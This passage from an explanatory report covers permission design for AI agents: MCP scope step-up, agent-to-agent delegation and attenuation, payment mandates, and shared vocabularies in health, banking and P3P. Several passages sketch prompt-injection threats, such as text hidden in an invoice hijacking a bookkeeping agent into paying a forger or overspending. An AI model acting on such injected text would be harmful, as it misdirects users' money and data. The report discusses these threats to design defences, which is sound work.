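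Soormally's server and the official client library each had some basis for what they did. Under the November 2025 specification, the server was expected to repeat the scopes the client already had, so the client could treat the list in each refusal as complete. The specification called the listed scopes "authoritative for satisfying the current request" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But MCP's security guidance and the older OAuth standard for bearer tokens both told servers to ask for exactly what an action needed. Soormally's server followed that advice, and the client library replaced its old scopes with whatever the server listed.

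Soormally proposed that the server describe only the current action and the client keep track of everything else. The 2026 specification does this, so the client now requests the union of its earlier scopes and the new ones. The server therefore doesn't need to remember each client's scopes, which suits the 2026 version of MCP, where servers handle each request independently.

Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, shares it and then reads another:

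| Action | Request if the client replaces its scopes | Request under the union rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Edit it | `files:write` | `files:read files:write` |
| Share it | `files:share` | `files:read files:write files:share` |
| Read another | `files:read` again | None needed |

Replacing a token's scopes at each step-up keeps the token narrow, but the repeated requests soon make this approach unusable. The union rule stops those requests, but the agent can still edit and share files when it only needs to read one, because the step-up flow doesn't remove scopes the agent has finished using.

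A client could avoid both problems by keeping several narrow tokens and using the right one for each call. A stolen token would then expose less, although a hijacked agent might still be able to use all of them. The specification allows clients to handle a missing scope in "other, appropriate ways", which could include this approach, but the client would have to know which scopes each tool needs.

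The rule's wording also creates a problem for users who refuse part of a request. The step-up instructions tell the client to include scopes it previously *requested*, though elsewhere the specification refers to scopes previously *granted*. If a user unticks an optional scope on Cloudflare's consent screen, a client that follows the instructions literally will request it again next time. The security guidance tells clients to remember recent refusals, which should help.

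The union proposal and the draft specification also left open whether a client should keep its accumulated scopes when its token stops working and the user has to authorize it again, as SamMorrowDrums (2026) noted in May in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*. One contributor wanted MCP's Python library to drop the extra scopes at that point, which seems sensible because the user has to return to the consent screen anyway. Under the July text, however, clients are to include previously granted scopes when they re-authorize.

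SamMorrowDrums works on GitHub's MCP server, which was going to keep repeating old scopes until at least VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could combine them. So the old and new approaches will coexist for a while.

A more ambitious alternative is to ask at the start for everything a task needs. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that the agent plan its steps, collect the scopes for all of them, and ask once per authorization server. An agent that had to read and edit a document, then add a calendar event, might request `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, if `drive.write` also covers reading. Jia and Peng acknowledge that the agent would hold access before and after it was needed, and that users might approve a long list blindly. They recommend grouping the scopes by step on the consent screen, reducing the token's access as steps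 finish, and revoking the token at the end. Their proposal would suit routine jobs, but Alice's assistant couldn't have planned its request this way because it didn't know on Monday that it would need to book a park.

### A shared procedure without shared terms

Jia and Peng's agent would also need to know in advance which scopes each tool requires, and MCP has no standard way to publish this. It standardises how a server specifies that it requires `files:write` and how the client requests it, but not what `files:write` means or whether another server should use the same name. WunderGraph's server used `mcp:tools:call` for permission to call tools at all. MCP's guidance gives `mcp:tools-basic` as an example of a low-risk starting set.

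An agent can connect to a server it has never seen before because the client can copy an unfamiliar scope value from the server's refusal into its request without understanding it. Hammer-Lahav worried in 2010 that developers would expect scope values to work across services. MCP avoids this problem by having each server supply its own values when the client needs them.

But a client that can't interpret a scope's label can't explain it to the user or detect that the server has asked for too much. If a badly designed server requires `admin` to show a file, the client has to treat that scope as necessary. MCP servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but those labels are separate from scopes.

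In February 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) stated that there was "no guidance" on how to define and manage scopes for tools. Each server developer had to work it out alone.

GitHub's server shows why this is difficult. The same tool can need different scopes for different requests, because a private repository may require access that a public one doesn't. pcarleton explains in *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls* that the MCP server may not receive this information until GitHub's own systems reply. By then it may be too late to send a 403, since MCP's server software can begin its response before the tool has finished. GitHub therefore added separate software that reads each request before the tool runs.

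SamMorrowDrums's proposed code would make this easier by letting developers declare the scopes for each tool. Developers could also specify that a broader scope is enough, so that a token with `repo` could use a tool that requires `repo:read`. The declarations would stay on the server, though, so an agent still couldn't read them while planning a task.

### What changed after 2025

The basic design is older than the 2026 rules. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from March of that year, authorization was already optional, and local servers were not supposed to use it. According to WorkOS, the June 2025 specification clarified that MCP servers are resource servers, not authorization servers. A company could so leave logins and consent to an authorization server it already had. The November version included rules for choosing scopes and responding to refusals, with the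 ambiguity that Soormally ran into.

Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* describes the 2026 release as changing how MCP communicates much more than how it authorizes. Besides the union rule, most of the authorization changes in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) help clients deal safely with many authorization servers. Clients must now check the sender's name when an authorization code comes with one, and they can't reuse credentials from one authorization server at another. The release also deprecated an older way for clients to register automatically, but none of these changes made scopes more precise.

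### When an employer decides

A company whose employees use 20 MCP servers may not want each person to go through 20 consent screens. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed letting the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work apps, control access instead. Parecki, who also co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft, works for Okta, which sells an identity provider.

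MCP's maintainers declared the resulting extension, enterprise-managed authorization, stable in June 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works:

1. An employee logs in to the client with a work account, and the client keeps a signed proof of who they are.
2. When the agent needs an MCP server, the client sends this proof to the identity provider and asks for access to that server.
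3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, which may depend on the employee's group or role. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed grant.
4. The client exchanges the grant for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, and calls the tool as usual.

The employee never sees a consent screen for the server. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Claude and VS Code were among the first clients, and the first servers included Asana, Atlassian and Figma. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an engineer at one customer says it connected 2,000 employees without extra steps.

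According to the IETF (2025) draft behind the extension, ordinary OAuth connections between two apps are invisible to the employer's identity provider, so nobody may know what employees have connected. With central control, administrators can see these connections, keep personal accounts separate from work tools, and remove a departing employee's access in one place. MCP's documentation says that removal takes effect immediately, but Anthropic recommends short-lived access tokens so that an old token doesn't keep working.

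With the extension, the administrator has to understand the scopes instead of employees. In a sample request from WorkOS, the client asks the identity provider for `chat.read` and `chat.history`, and the chat service decides what those scopes mean. Employees lose the chance to object, for example if they don't want an agent reading their direct messages.

The policy is also based on the employee's job, not on what they have asked the agent to do. If sales staff can read every customer record and one of them asks an agent for a single phone number, the agent may get a token that covers all the records.

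## How is authority limited when agents hire other agents or spend money?

MCP connects an agent to tools, but an agent can also hand part of its work to another agent, perhaps one run by a different company. One way to do this is through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and that reached version 1.0 in March 2026. A2A standardizes how agents ask for more authority, but each deployment decides what an approval means. Protocols for agent payments are much more specific, with agreed fields for the payee, maximum amount and expiry date, none of which fits in an ordinary scope.

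### What an agent's card declares

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and how clients should authenticate. The card can also list the OAuth scopes a client needs, either for the whole agent or for one skill. The sample card in the A2A specification, for a route-planning agent, lists `openid`, `profile` and `email`. Those scopes let the agent identify the user but don't limit what it may do for them.

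Each deployment chooses its own scopes, and they can be narrow or broad. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* gives the very narrow example `calculator_a2a_execute`. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists two scopes, either of which lets a client follow a task, and one of them, `cloud-platform`, covers all of Google Cloud.

Scopes for individual skills are also hard to enforce because an A2A request has no field for the skill. The client sends a message, often in plain language, and the receiving agent works out what to do. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, explains that software guarding the agent therefore has no skill name to check against its rules. A language model may have to interpret the request to determine which permission applies. AGNTCY suggests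 an extension in which the caller declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the caller's permissions, since otherwise a caller could gain new ones by declaring them.

If an agent lacks the authority for a step, it can pause the task by setting its status to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explaining what it needs. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Alice could then see why her assistant wanted to book a park, although she would still have to trust the agent's explanation.

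A2A doesn't define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. But under the specification's current draft, according to AGNTCY, pausing a task doesn't authorize anything by itself, and an approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. Ghumare (2026) adds in *A2A v1.0* that the credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent along the chain could read it if it were passed through them.

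### Three agents and one invoice

Suppose the user's assistant finds the plumber's invoice, which is for $140. It gives the invoice to a bookkeeping agent, which hires a payment agent. Each one needs less authority than the one before:

| Agent | What it may read | What it may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Messages from the plumber | The plumber, once, up to $200 |
| Bookkeeping agent | The invoice | The plumber, once, up to $140 |
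| Payment agent | Nothing in the mailbox | The plumber, once, exactly $140 |

Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". An agent can pass on some or all of the authority it received, but never more. If text hidden in the invoice hijacks the bookkeeping agent, that agent still can't let the payment agent read the mailbox or pay $190, even though the user would have let the assistant spend that much.

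To enforce this, whoever issues the payment agent's token has to compare it with the bookkeeping agent's permissions, not the user's full permissions. Amounts are easy to compare. A server can also compare its own scopes with each other, but it has no general way to tell whether another company's `payments.create` is narrower than Coinbase's `wallet:transactions:send`.

Checking each link separately isn't enough either. The bookkeeping agent could hire two payment agents and let each pay $140. Neither would have more authority than the bookkeeping agent, but together they could spend $280. Someone has to keep a running total, or issue a permission that works only once for the whole chain.

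OAuth has an extension called token exchange, RFC 8693, that can record such a chain:

1. The bookkeeping agent sends the authorization server the token it received for the job, along with proof of its own identity. It also names the access it wants.
2. The server decides whether this agent may act for the user.
3. If so, the server issues a new token that still names the user but adds the agent as the current actor.

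When the payment agent does the same, the server puts the earlier actors inside the new entry. The final token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

Here the top-level `sub` is the user, and the outermost `act` is the agent making the call. The `act` entries nested inside it show who hired that agent.

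This makes a good audit trail, but it doesn't narrow the authority. The standard lets the authorization server choose the new token's scope, and services are supposed to ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a call. A bank could later see from the token that the bookkeeping agent was involved, but under the standard it shouldn't refuse a payment for that reason.

Specialists disagree about how far OAuth can be extended to AI agents. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) want to build on OAuth and other existing standards, because isolated new designs could be incompatible. Their employers include OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) think OAuth suits chains of agents poorly, because each link needs another token and nobody can change a token's contents after it is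 issued.

Ibrahim and Li would instead store each delegation as a link in a graph and check the chain at each call. A delegation could carry a condition such as "expires in 10 seconds", and removing the assistant's link could cut off both agents below it. But every service would have to check the graph, which is easier within one company than between a mail provider and a bank. According to an IETF (2026) draft on trust between agents, no standard yet specifies how a service can verify that an agent created by another hasn't gained extra scope.

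### What the user signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 companies supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which will continue standardising it.

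AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user therefore approves purchases on a screen that no language model controls. The approval becomes a signed record called a mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

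Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, what the user approves depends on whether they are present for the purchase. A user who is present sees the final basket and price, and signs for exactly that. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, such as buying a pair of shoes only if the price drops below $100. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. The merchant and the payment companies have to check that purchase against the user's limits with ordinary code, not a language model. A merchant who isn't sure what the user wanted can require the user to come back and confirm.

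AP2 also lets a trusted company that provides the agent sign for the user. The merchant then has to trust that company's account of what the user approved.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, is simpler. The agent's platform sends the user's card details to a payment processor, which returns a single-use token with an "allowance". The protocol's *Delegate payment* document requires six fields in each allowance, including a maximum amount, a merchant and an expiry time.

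| | AP2 Payment Mandate | Agentic Commerce Protocol allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Exact if the user is present, otherwise a range or total budget | A maximum |
| Merchant | One payee, or a list to choose from | One merchant |
| Expiry | Optional, but as short as possible is recommended when the user is away | Required |
| Number of payments | One, unless the user allows more | One |
| User's presence | Different procedures for present and absent users | No field, but each allowance covers a single checkout session |
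| Signature | The user's or a trusted agent provider's | No field for the user's signature |

Rival processors have adopted the same allowance. Adyen, Worldpay and Checkout.com (in its *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference) all document the same six field names. This makes the allowance more portable than mail or file scopes, but not completely portable. The specification calls for lowercase `usd`, while Adyen's and Checkout.com's examples use `USD`. Adyen also expects `merchant_id` to contain its own account name for the merchant, so a shop that uses two processors will have two merchant IDs.

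The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly deals with identity, having agents sign their web requests so that shops can distinguish approved agents from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce give an agent a token to use in place of the card number and let the cardholder limit what the agent buys. These schemes can work alongside AP2, in which a network may check the Payment Mandate and return a credential for that purchase only.

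### The plumber's invoice as a mandate

AP2 can express the payment half of "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and pay it, up to $200." The central part of the open Payment Mandate would look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 20000
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
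      "allowed": [
        { "id": "plumber-17", "name": "Riverside Plumbing" }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "exp": 1797033600
}
```

The maximum is in cents, so 20000 means $200. The mandate expires at the end of 11 December 2026. A complete mandate would also include the agent's public key, a link to the matching Checkout Mandate and a signature. When the agent finds the $140 invoice, it signs a closed mandate for 14000 cents, and the payment provider checks the amount, payee and date.

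This is far more precise than `payment_intent.outbound:write`, but the errand can still go wrong in several ways. The agent fills in the mandate before the user sees it. If the agent has already read the forged invoice, it may name the forger as the payee, and the user has to notice. The mandate would also allow a $200 payment for the $140 invoice. The closed mandate contains a hash of the plumber's bill, a kind of fingerprint from which the payment provider can't read the total, so the plumber or the plumber's payment processor would have to catch the overpayment.

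The plumber also has to take part, because AP2 requires the merchant to supply a signed checkout, and a PDF attached to an email doesn't count. The assistant can't simply pass its mandate to the bookkeeping agent, because the current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

Confusion about units can also lead to the wrong spending limit. AP2 defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation sets the maximum to `100.50`. A developer who followed that example and wrote `200` for $200 would set a limit of $2.

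### Typed capabilities for everything else

Several newer protocols try to bring this precision to other actions. In the Agent Auth Protocol, from the makers of the open-source login library Better Auth, a service publishes a list of capabilities, which are named actions with defined inputs. A grant can restrict those inputs. For example, a bank could offer a transfer capability, and a user could grant an agent that capability for amounts up to $200.

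Hardt's AAuth starts with the agent's identity. Each agent has its own cryptographic key and signs its requests, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Services can still use scopes, but a companion proposal lets them describe access as particular operations in their API. (The 2025 OAuth draft that White reviewed was also called AAuth, but it is a different proposal.)

Both protocols were still drafts in 2026, and there was little public evidence that large services used them. A competing IETF draft from July 2026, called AAP, proposes short-lived "capability grant tokens" and a separate record for delegation between agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so this doesn't mean the organisation has endorsed it.

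AGNTCY's identity software already enforces simpler rules, which administrators write for individual tools such as `gmail_find_email`. Depending on the rule, the software allows the call, denies it or asks a person. It checks the rule when the agent makes the call, so a change can take effect on the next call. But the rule gives an agent standing permission to use a tool, whatever the task. AGNTCY has also sketched a token for a single task, though it doesn't issue such tokens yet. The token names the action, the service and the user, and borrows its structured fields from Rich Authorization Requests.

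Typed capabilities can express more than scopes, but they aren't automatically more portable, because services that share a format for limits can still interpret the same limit differently. For example, two banks could both accept a $200 limit on transfers, but one might count its fee toward the $200 while the other adds it afterwards.

### Why payments came first

Payments need only a few basic actions, such as charging a card and issuing a refund. But an agreed list of permissions for code repositories would soon need new entries, as GitHub's own list does.

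Money also comes in standard units. Currency codes are set internationally, and software can easily check that an amount of 14000 is within a limit of 20000. AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol use different field names, but converting a limit from one to the other is easy. Merchants, banks and card networks had a working system for exchanging this information before AI agents, and all of them lose money if fraud is not controlled.

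Cardholders can already dispute charges, and under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its processor still handle refunds and chargebacks. But if an agent misunderstands its instructions and buys the wrong thing within the user's limits, it isn't clear who should pay. AP2 leaves that question open, but it produces signed evidence that could help decide a dispute. The industry could therefore agree on fields without first agreeing on who is liable, though it helped that most mistaken payments can be reversed.

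There is much less agreement on how to specify the goods. AP2's Checkout Mandate can list acceptable items, such as red or blue shoes, but it identifies them by codes that are often the shop's own stock numbers. There is no standard code for "comfortable shoes for a wedding" or "messages about the plumber".

Some other tasks resemble payments. When booking a park, Alice could limit the action, place, date and any fee in advance. Calendars have shared formats for dates and times. Email also has standard fields, so services could agree on a permission to read messages received from one address since Monday, or to send a message to one recipient.

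Access to a mailbox or a folder of files is harder to limit than spending because the risk depends on the content, and sensitivity can't be counted like dollars. A service could limit an agent to ten messages, but one of them might contain a password-reset link. A bank can also return a mistaken $140 payment, but no one can undo the disclosure of a medical result to a stranger.

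## Where has a shared permission vocabulary worked?

OAuth has a standard format for requests that name a payee and an amount, but each service decides what those requests mean. Shared vocabularies have worked best for health records, bank accounts and logins, where services also agreed on what the terms mean. A more ambitious vocabulary for websites' privacy practices failed, largely because sites could publish false descriptions without consequences.

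### One format, many meanings

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) is an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9396. With RAR, a client sends a structured description of the access it wants instead of a scope label. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, require each description to have a `type`, which determines what else it can contain. They also define five optional fields that any service can reuse:

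| Field | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| `locations` | Where the access applies, usually a server's web address |
| `actions` | What the client may do, such as read or write |
| `datatypes` | The kind of data, such as contacts or photos |
| `identifier` | One particular resource, such as a bank account |
| `privileges` | A level of access, such as administrator |

Suppose the agent has found the plumber's $140 invoice, and the user's bank has defined a type called `payment_initiation`. The agent could ask for permission to pay like this:

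```
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "identifier": "checking-4821",
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "USD",
      "amount": "140.00"
    },
    "creditorName": "Riverside Plumbing",
    "creditorAccount": { "accountNumber": "000123456789" }
  }
]
```

Here `identifier` is the account to pay from, and the bank defines the last three fields itself. The consent screen can show the user the payee and the exact amount, and the bank can refuse to pay anyone else or any other sum. If the agent doesn't know which account to use, it may be able to omit `identifier`. The user then picks an account on the consent screen, and the bank adds it to the grant.

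RAR also solves a problem with Hardt's 2010 proposal, in which `PHOTOS PROFILE READ WRITE` didn't show which access went with which resource. Within one RAR object, every action applies to every type of data. A client that wants read access to contacts but only write access to photos sends two objects.

But the bank defines what `payment_initiation` means, including how many payments this request allows. Another bank might call the same thing `transfer`, or use the same name and expect the amount in cents. If a request contains a type or field that the bank's authorization server doesn't recognise, the server must reject it. That is much safer than ignoring an unfamiliar spending limit, but it means the agent can't reuse its request at the second bank.

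"OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (RAR), by Lodderstedt and colleagues, recommends that standards meant for many servers name each permission type with a web address, so that two designers don't accidentally choose the same name. This keeps definitions distinct, but other services still have to adopt them. RAR also has no general way to tell whether one request asks for more access than another, so an agent that passes on part of its authority still has to know each service's rules.

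An agent may not be able to look up which details a bank requires in a permission request. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) points out that Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) has no standard way to publish a description of a request type, so clients rely on separate arrangements to learn the format. Zehavi, who works for Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes letting clients download these descriptions and having servers explain which details are missing from a request. An agent could then write a valid request to an unfamiliar bank, though every bank might still use a different format.

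RAR can express far more than scopes, but it repeats the compromise that OAuth's designers made in 2010.

### SMART on FHIR

Health care had a standard description of its data, which most industries lack. The standards organisation HL7 maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines record types such as `Immunization` and `Observation` (a measurement or finding, such as a blood test or a blood pressure reading). SMART on FHIR is a set of rules for connecting apps to these records through OAuth, and its scopes use the same record types.

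HL7's *SMART App Launch* explains how the scopes changed between versions. In version 1, an app could ask for all of a patient's observations, but not for a particular kind. Version 2 added filters. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* gives an example that covers only laboratory results:

```
Version 1:
patient/Observation.read

Version 2:
patient/Observation.rs?category=http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/observation-category|laboratory
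```

The first part of a version 2 scope is `patient`, `user` or `system`, which determines whose records it covers. The record type comes next, followed by letters for the allowed actions: create (`c`), read (`r`), update (`u`), delete (`d`) and search (`s`). Everything after the question mark is a filter. The long web address identifies a shared list of categories, so "laboratory" has the same meaning at every hospital that uses the list.

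Developers build the scope they need from standard parts, so HL7 didn't have to invent a label for every combination, as the imaginary office service did when it ended up with 324. The filters use a search syntax that FHIR already had. Software can also compare simple scopes, because `Observation.rs` is defined as `Observation.r` and `Observation.s` together.

How well a filter works depends on how the records are categorized. A scope for laboratory results covers every record marked as one, even if the record also belongs to another category the patient would rather keep private. Apps can also still request access to everything. Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, the documentation for one health-data portal, lists `patient/*.rs`, which lets an app read and search all of a patient's records that the portal supports.

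At first, HL7 accepted broad access. Its *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* described giving apps broad sets of data as consistent with common practice. Adoption wasn't entirely voluntary, since a US federal rule finalised in 2020 required certified health-record software to support SMART.

A similar scope for email might be `mail/Message.r?from=plumber@example.com`, but no such scope is in general use.

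### Open banking in Britain

Britain's competition regulator ordered nine large banks to give other companies' apps access to customers' accounts, if the customers agreed. The banks had to use a common interface, which also gave them a common list of permissions. Open Banking's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) sets out what each permission covers and how to describe it to customers. Open Banking is the body that maintains the standard. Some of its permissions are:

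| Permission | Wording for the customer | Data included |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts Basic | "Any other name by which you refer to this account" | The account's nickname and currency |
| Accounts Detail | "Your account name, number and sort-code" | The same, plus the details that identify the account |
| Balances | "Your account balance" | The balance and any credit line |
| Transactions Basic | "Your transactions" | Amounts, dates and references, but not who paid or was paid |
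| Transactions Detail | "Details of your transactions" | The same, plus who paid or was paid |

Both the app and the bank have to use this wording. They first show broader headings, such as "Your Account Transactions", and let the customer open each one to see the permissions inside. Open Banking says its customer research found that this grouping helped people understand what they were sharing. The headings exist only on the screen, so the bank can still enforce permissions in more detail than most customers want to read.

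The wording could still be clearer. Few people would guess that an app needs "Details of your transactions", not just "Your transactions", to see whom they paid. An agent checking whether the user has paid a plumber would need that permission, which also reveals everyone else the user has paid.

The app registers the request with the bank before the customer approves it. In version 3.1.2 of Open Banking's *Account and Transaction API Specification*, the resulting record lists the permissions and may include an expiry date. Payment requests work in a similar way, with the amount and the payee's account in the record. For recurring payments of varying size, the record can include a maximum for each payment and for each period. For example, a customer could approve payments of up to £200 each to a plumber, and the bank would enforce the limit.

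Banks also know which companies are requesting data. According to Santander's *Open Banking Account Information*, companies that want account data need authorisation, and then enrol in a central directory that gives them the certificates to connect. This would make a fake budgeting app much harder to register than the fake Google Docs app was.

Other countries have borrowed the British terms. Payments NZ, which runs New Zealand's standard, reused British guidance on permission codes. The United Arab Emirates puts the codes, which take their meaning from open banking, inside RAR objects. In Nebras' *Bank Data Sharing*, documentation for the country's open-finance scheme, a request can contain the permission `ReadAccountsBasic` in a RAR object whose type is `urn:openfinanceuae:account-access-consent:v2.1`. Because that type is specific to the UAE, a developer would still have to adapt a British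 app to work there.

### Prescribed wording in Australia

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people share data from their bank or energy company with accredited businesses. Its standards link scopes to the words that consumers see. For example, *Consent Scopes* from Basiq, which sells software for connecting to Australian banks, pairs `bank:accounts.basic:read` with "Account name, type and balance".

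The Data Standards Body's *02. Confirmation*, a page of guidelines for the scheme, requires both the company sharing the data and the company receiving it to use the standard wording when a company requests data, when consumers review what they have shared, and when they withdraw access. Companies should also add details where helpful.

The British and Australian permission vocabularies each work across the banks in their own country, but neither works in both countries. A developer who knows the British permissions could easily misread the Australian ones, because "basic" account data includes the balance in Australia, while in Britain the balance is a separate permission.

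Australian officials planned from early on to test consent with the public, and the competition regulator proposed making comprehension testing part of setting the standards. Consumer Data Standards' *Consumer Experience Workstream Update* reports that the 10 participants in one early round understood the idea of consent poorly and thought it was much the same as permission.

The most detailed results are in the Data Standards Body's *Consent Review Research Report (Q3 2022, R1-3)* (2023). From September to November 2022, 290 people took part in interviews, surveys and trials of prototype consent screens for a personal finance service. The researchers wanted to know whether they could simplify the process without making consent less informed. They scored the existing process in the first round and a simplified version in the third:

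| Score out of 100 | Existing process | Simplified process |
|---|---|---|
| Empowering and voluntary | 63.32 | 52.81 |
| Informed and comprehensible | 74.10 | 66.31 |
| Trustworthy | 49.21 | 45.49 |
| Total | 62.21 | 54.87 |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant. One of them arose because the new version no longer made people tick boxes for data the service required, and the scoring formula had counted those ticks as engagement. The Data Standards Body concluded that simplifying the process wouldn't meaningfully affect comprehension. That may be right, but every score fell, and the differences that weren't statistically significant could still be real.

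The results for wording were more encouraging, because people easily understood the banking terms, both as lists and in short paragraphs. But research on energy and telecoms in 2020 and 2022 had found some jargon unavoidable, so the same method of writing and testing standard terms can work better in one industry than another.

The 74% score combines several measures, so it doesn't show that 74% of people could predict what an app would see. The researchers compared two versions of one consent process, not standard wording with each company's own wording, so it is unclear how much the standard terms helped.

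The study is also relevant to Cloudflare's decision to tick optional scopes by default. Participants expected to opt in to anything the service didn't need, and some saw ticking a box for required data as a false choice. The Data Standards Body suggested showing required data without a checkbox and continuing to ban pre-ticked boxes for optional data.

### A few scopes for identity

OpenID Connect, which adds logins to OAuth, has the most widely shared scopes. It defines `profile`, `email`, `address` and `phone`, and each covers a fixed set of facts about the user. For example, `email` covers the user's email address and whether the login service has verified it.

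The `profile` scope works in very different industries. Wasatch's health portal accepts it alongside its medical scopes. Australia's Consumer Data Right also uses it, and since 2022 has prescribed the wording consumers see for it.

OpenID Connect's scopes only let an application read details such as names and email addresses, which mean much the same thing everywhere, so there was little to disagree about. The `profile` scope is quite coarse, though, covering a person's name, picture, gender and birth date, among other things. A client that wants only some of these can request them individually through the separate `claims` parameter. OpenID Connect also doesn't specify how to explain the scopes to users, who can find wording like Google's "See your personal info" worryingly vague.

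### P3P

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was supposed to spare people from reading privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published it in 2002. A website would describe its privacy practices in a standard vocabulary, and the user's browser would compare them with the user's preferences. P3P's designers faced the same choice between detail and simplicity, although P3P didn't grant permissions as OAuth does.

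Cranor, who helped design P3P, describes how the working group made its vocabulary in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012). The vocabulary had 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention policies. At one point the group had about three dozen proposed types of recipient, because companies wanted to distinguish between sharing with subsidiaries, business partners and so on. The group settled on six, and Cranor later found no use for showing people more than three.

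Critics called the vocabulary both too complicated and not expressive enough. Some website owners misunderstood the terms. For instance, commercial sites declared that they kept data for "historical" purposes, a term meant for government archives. The compact policy, a shorter format for cookies, couldn't show which practice applied to which data. If a site shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself, its compact policy would suggest that it shared both.

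Compact policies mattered because Microsoft's Internet Explorer used them to decide which cookies to block. Under the default settings, it worked like this:

1. A company other than the site the user was visiting, such as an advertiser, tried to set a cookie.
2. The browser looked for a compact policy, which was a string of three- and four-character codes. If there wasn't one, it blocked the cookie.
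3. If there was one, the browser checked it for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unacceptable. If it found any, it blocked the cookie.
4. It ignored codes it didn't recognise, and didn't check whether any required codes were missing.

This gave companies a strong reason to publish a compact policy but very little reason to make it accurate. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 (34%). Some were typos, such as `TIA` for `TAI`. Others weren't serious attempts at a policy. Amazon's was the made-up code `AMZN`, and Facebook's was at one time `HONK`. Internet Explorer would have accepted 99% of all the policies.

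Many sites had copied their policies. Microsoft's support website recommended the policy `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose cookies were being blocked, although it lacked required codes. Leon and colleagues found that policy 2,756 times. Another policy, from a technology blog, contained no formal errors and appeared 4,360 times. They checked 30 of the sites using the blog's policy by hand. Only 10 had a readable privacy policy that mentioned cookies, and none of those 10 matched the codes.

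Internet Explorer could block an honest company's cookies because of the practices it disclosed, while accepting cookies from a company that published nonsense. Some later versions offered stricter checking, but it was off by default.

Outside oversight didn't help much either. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies (34%) had errors, about the same rate as for all the websites in the study. TRUSTe acknowledged that its reviews didn't normally cover P3P. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that P3P statements were legally binding, but as of June 2012, according to Cranor, none had taken public enforcement action over one.

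P3P never became common enough for users to rely on. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues) found it on 10% of sites in the top 20 results for typical searches, and 21% for shopping searches. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never supported it. The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies were interested, leaving an improved version unfinished. W3C retired that version in 2018.

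Cranor argues that the biggest obstacle to P3P was the lack of incentives, not the vocabulary. One of Cranor's experiments supports this. Researchers built a shopping search engine that turned P3P policies into a simple privacy rating, and asked 89 people to buy two items with their own credit cards. The shops with the best privacy policies charged the most. Without ratings, most people bought from the cheapest shops, but a significant number paid extra for privacy when they saw the ratings. So people could use the vocabulary once software had summarised it, provided the sites had told the truth.

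### What the successes had in common

The successful vocabularies resemble each other in several ways, though P3P had some of the same features:

| | Shared definitions of the data | Who required or checked it | Domain | Wording for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
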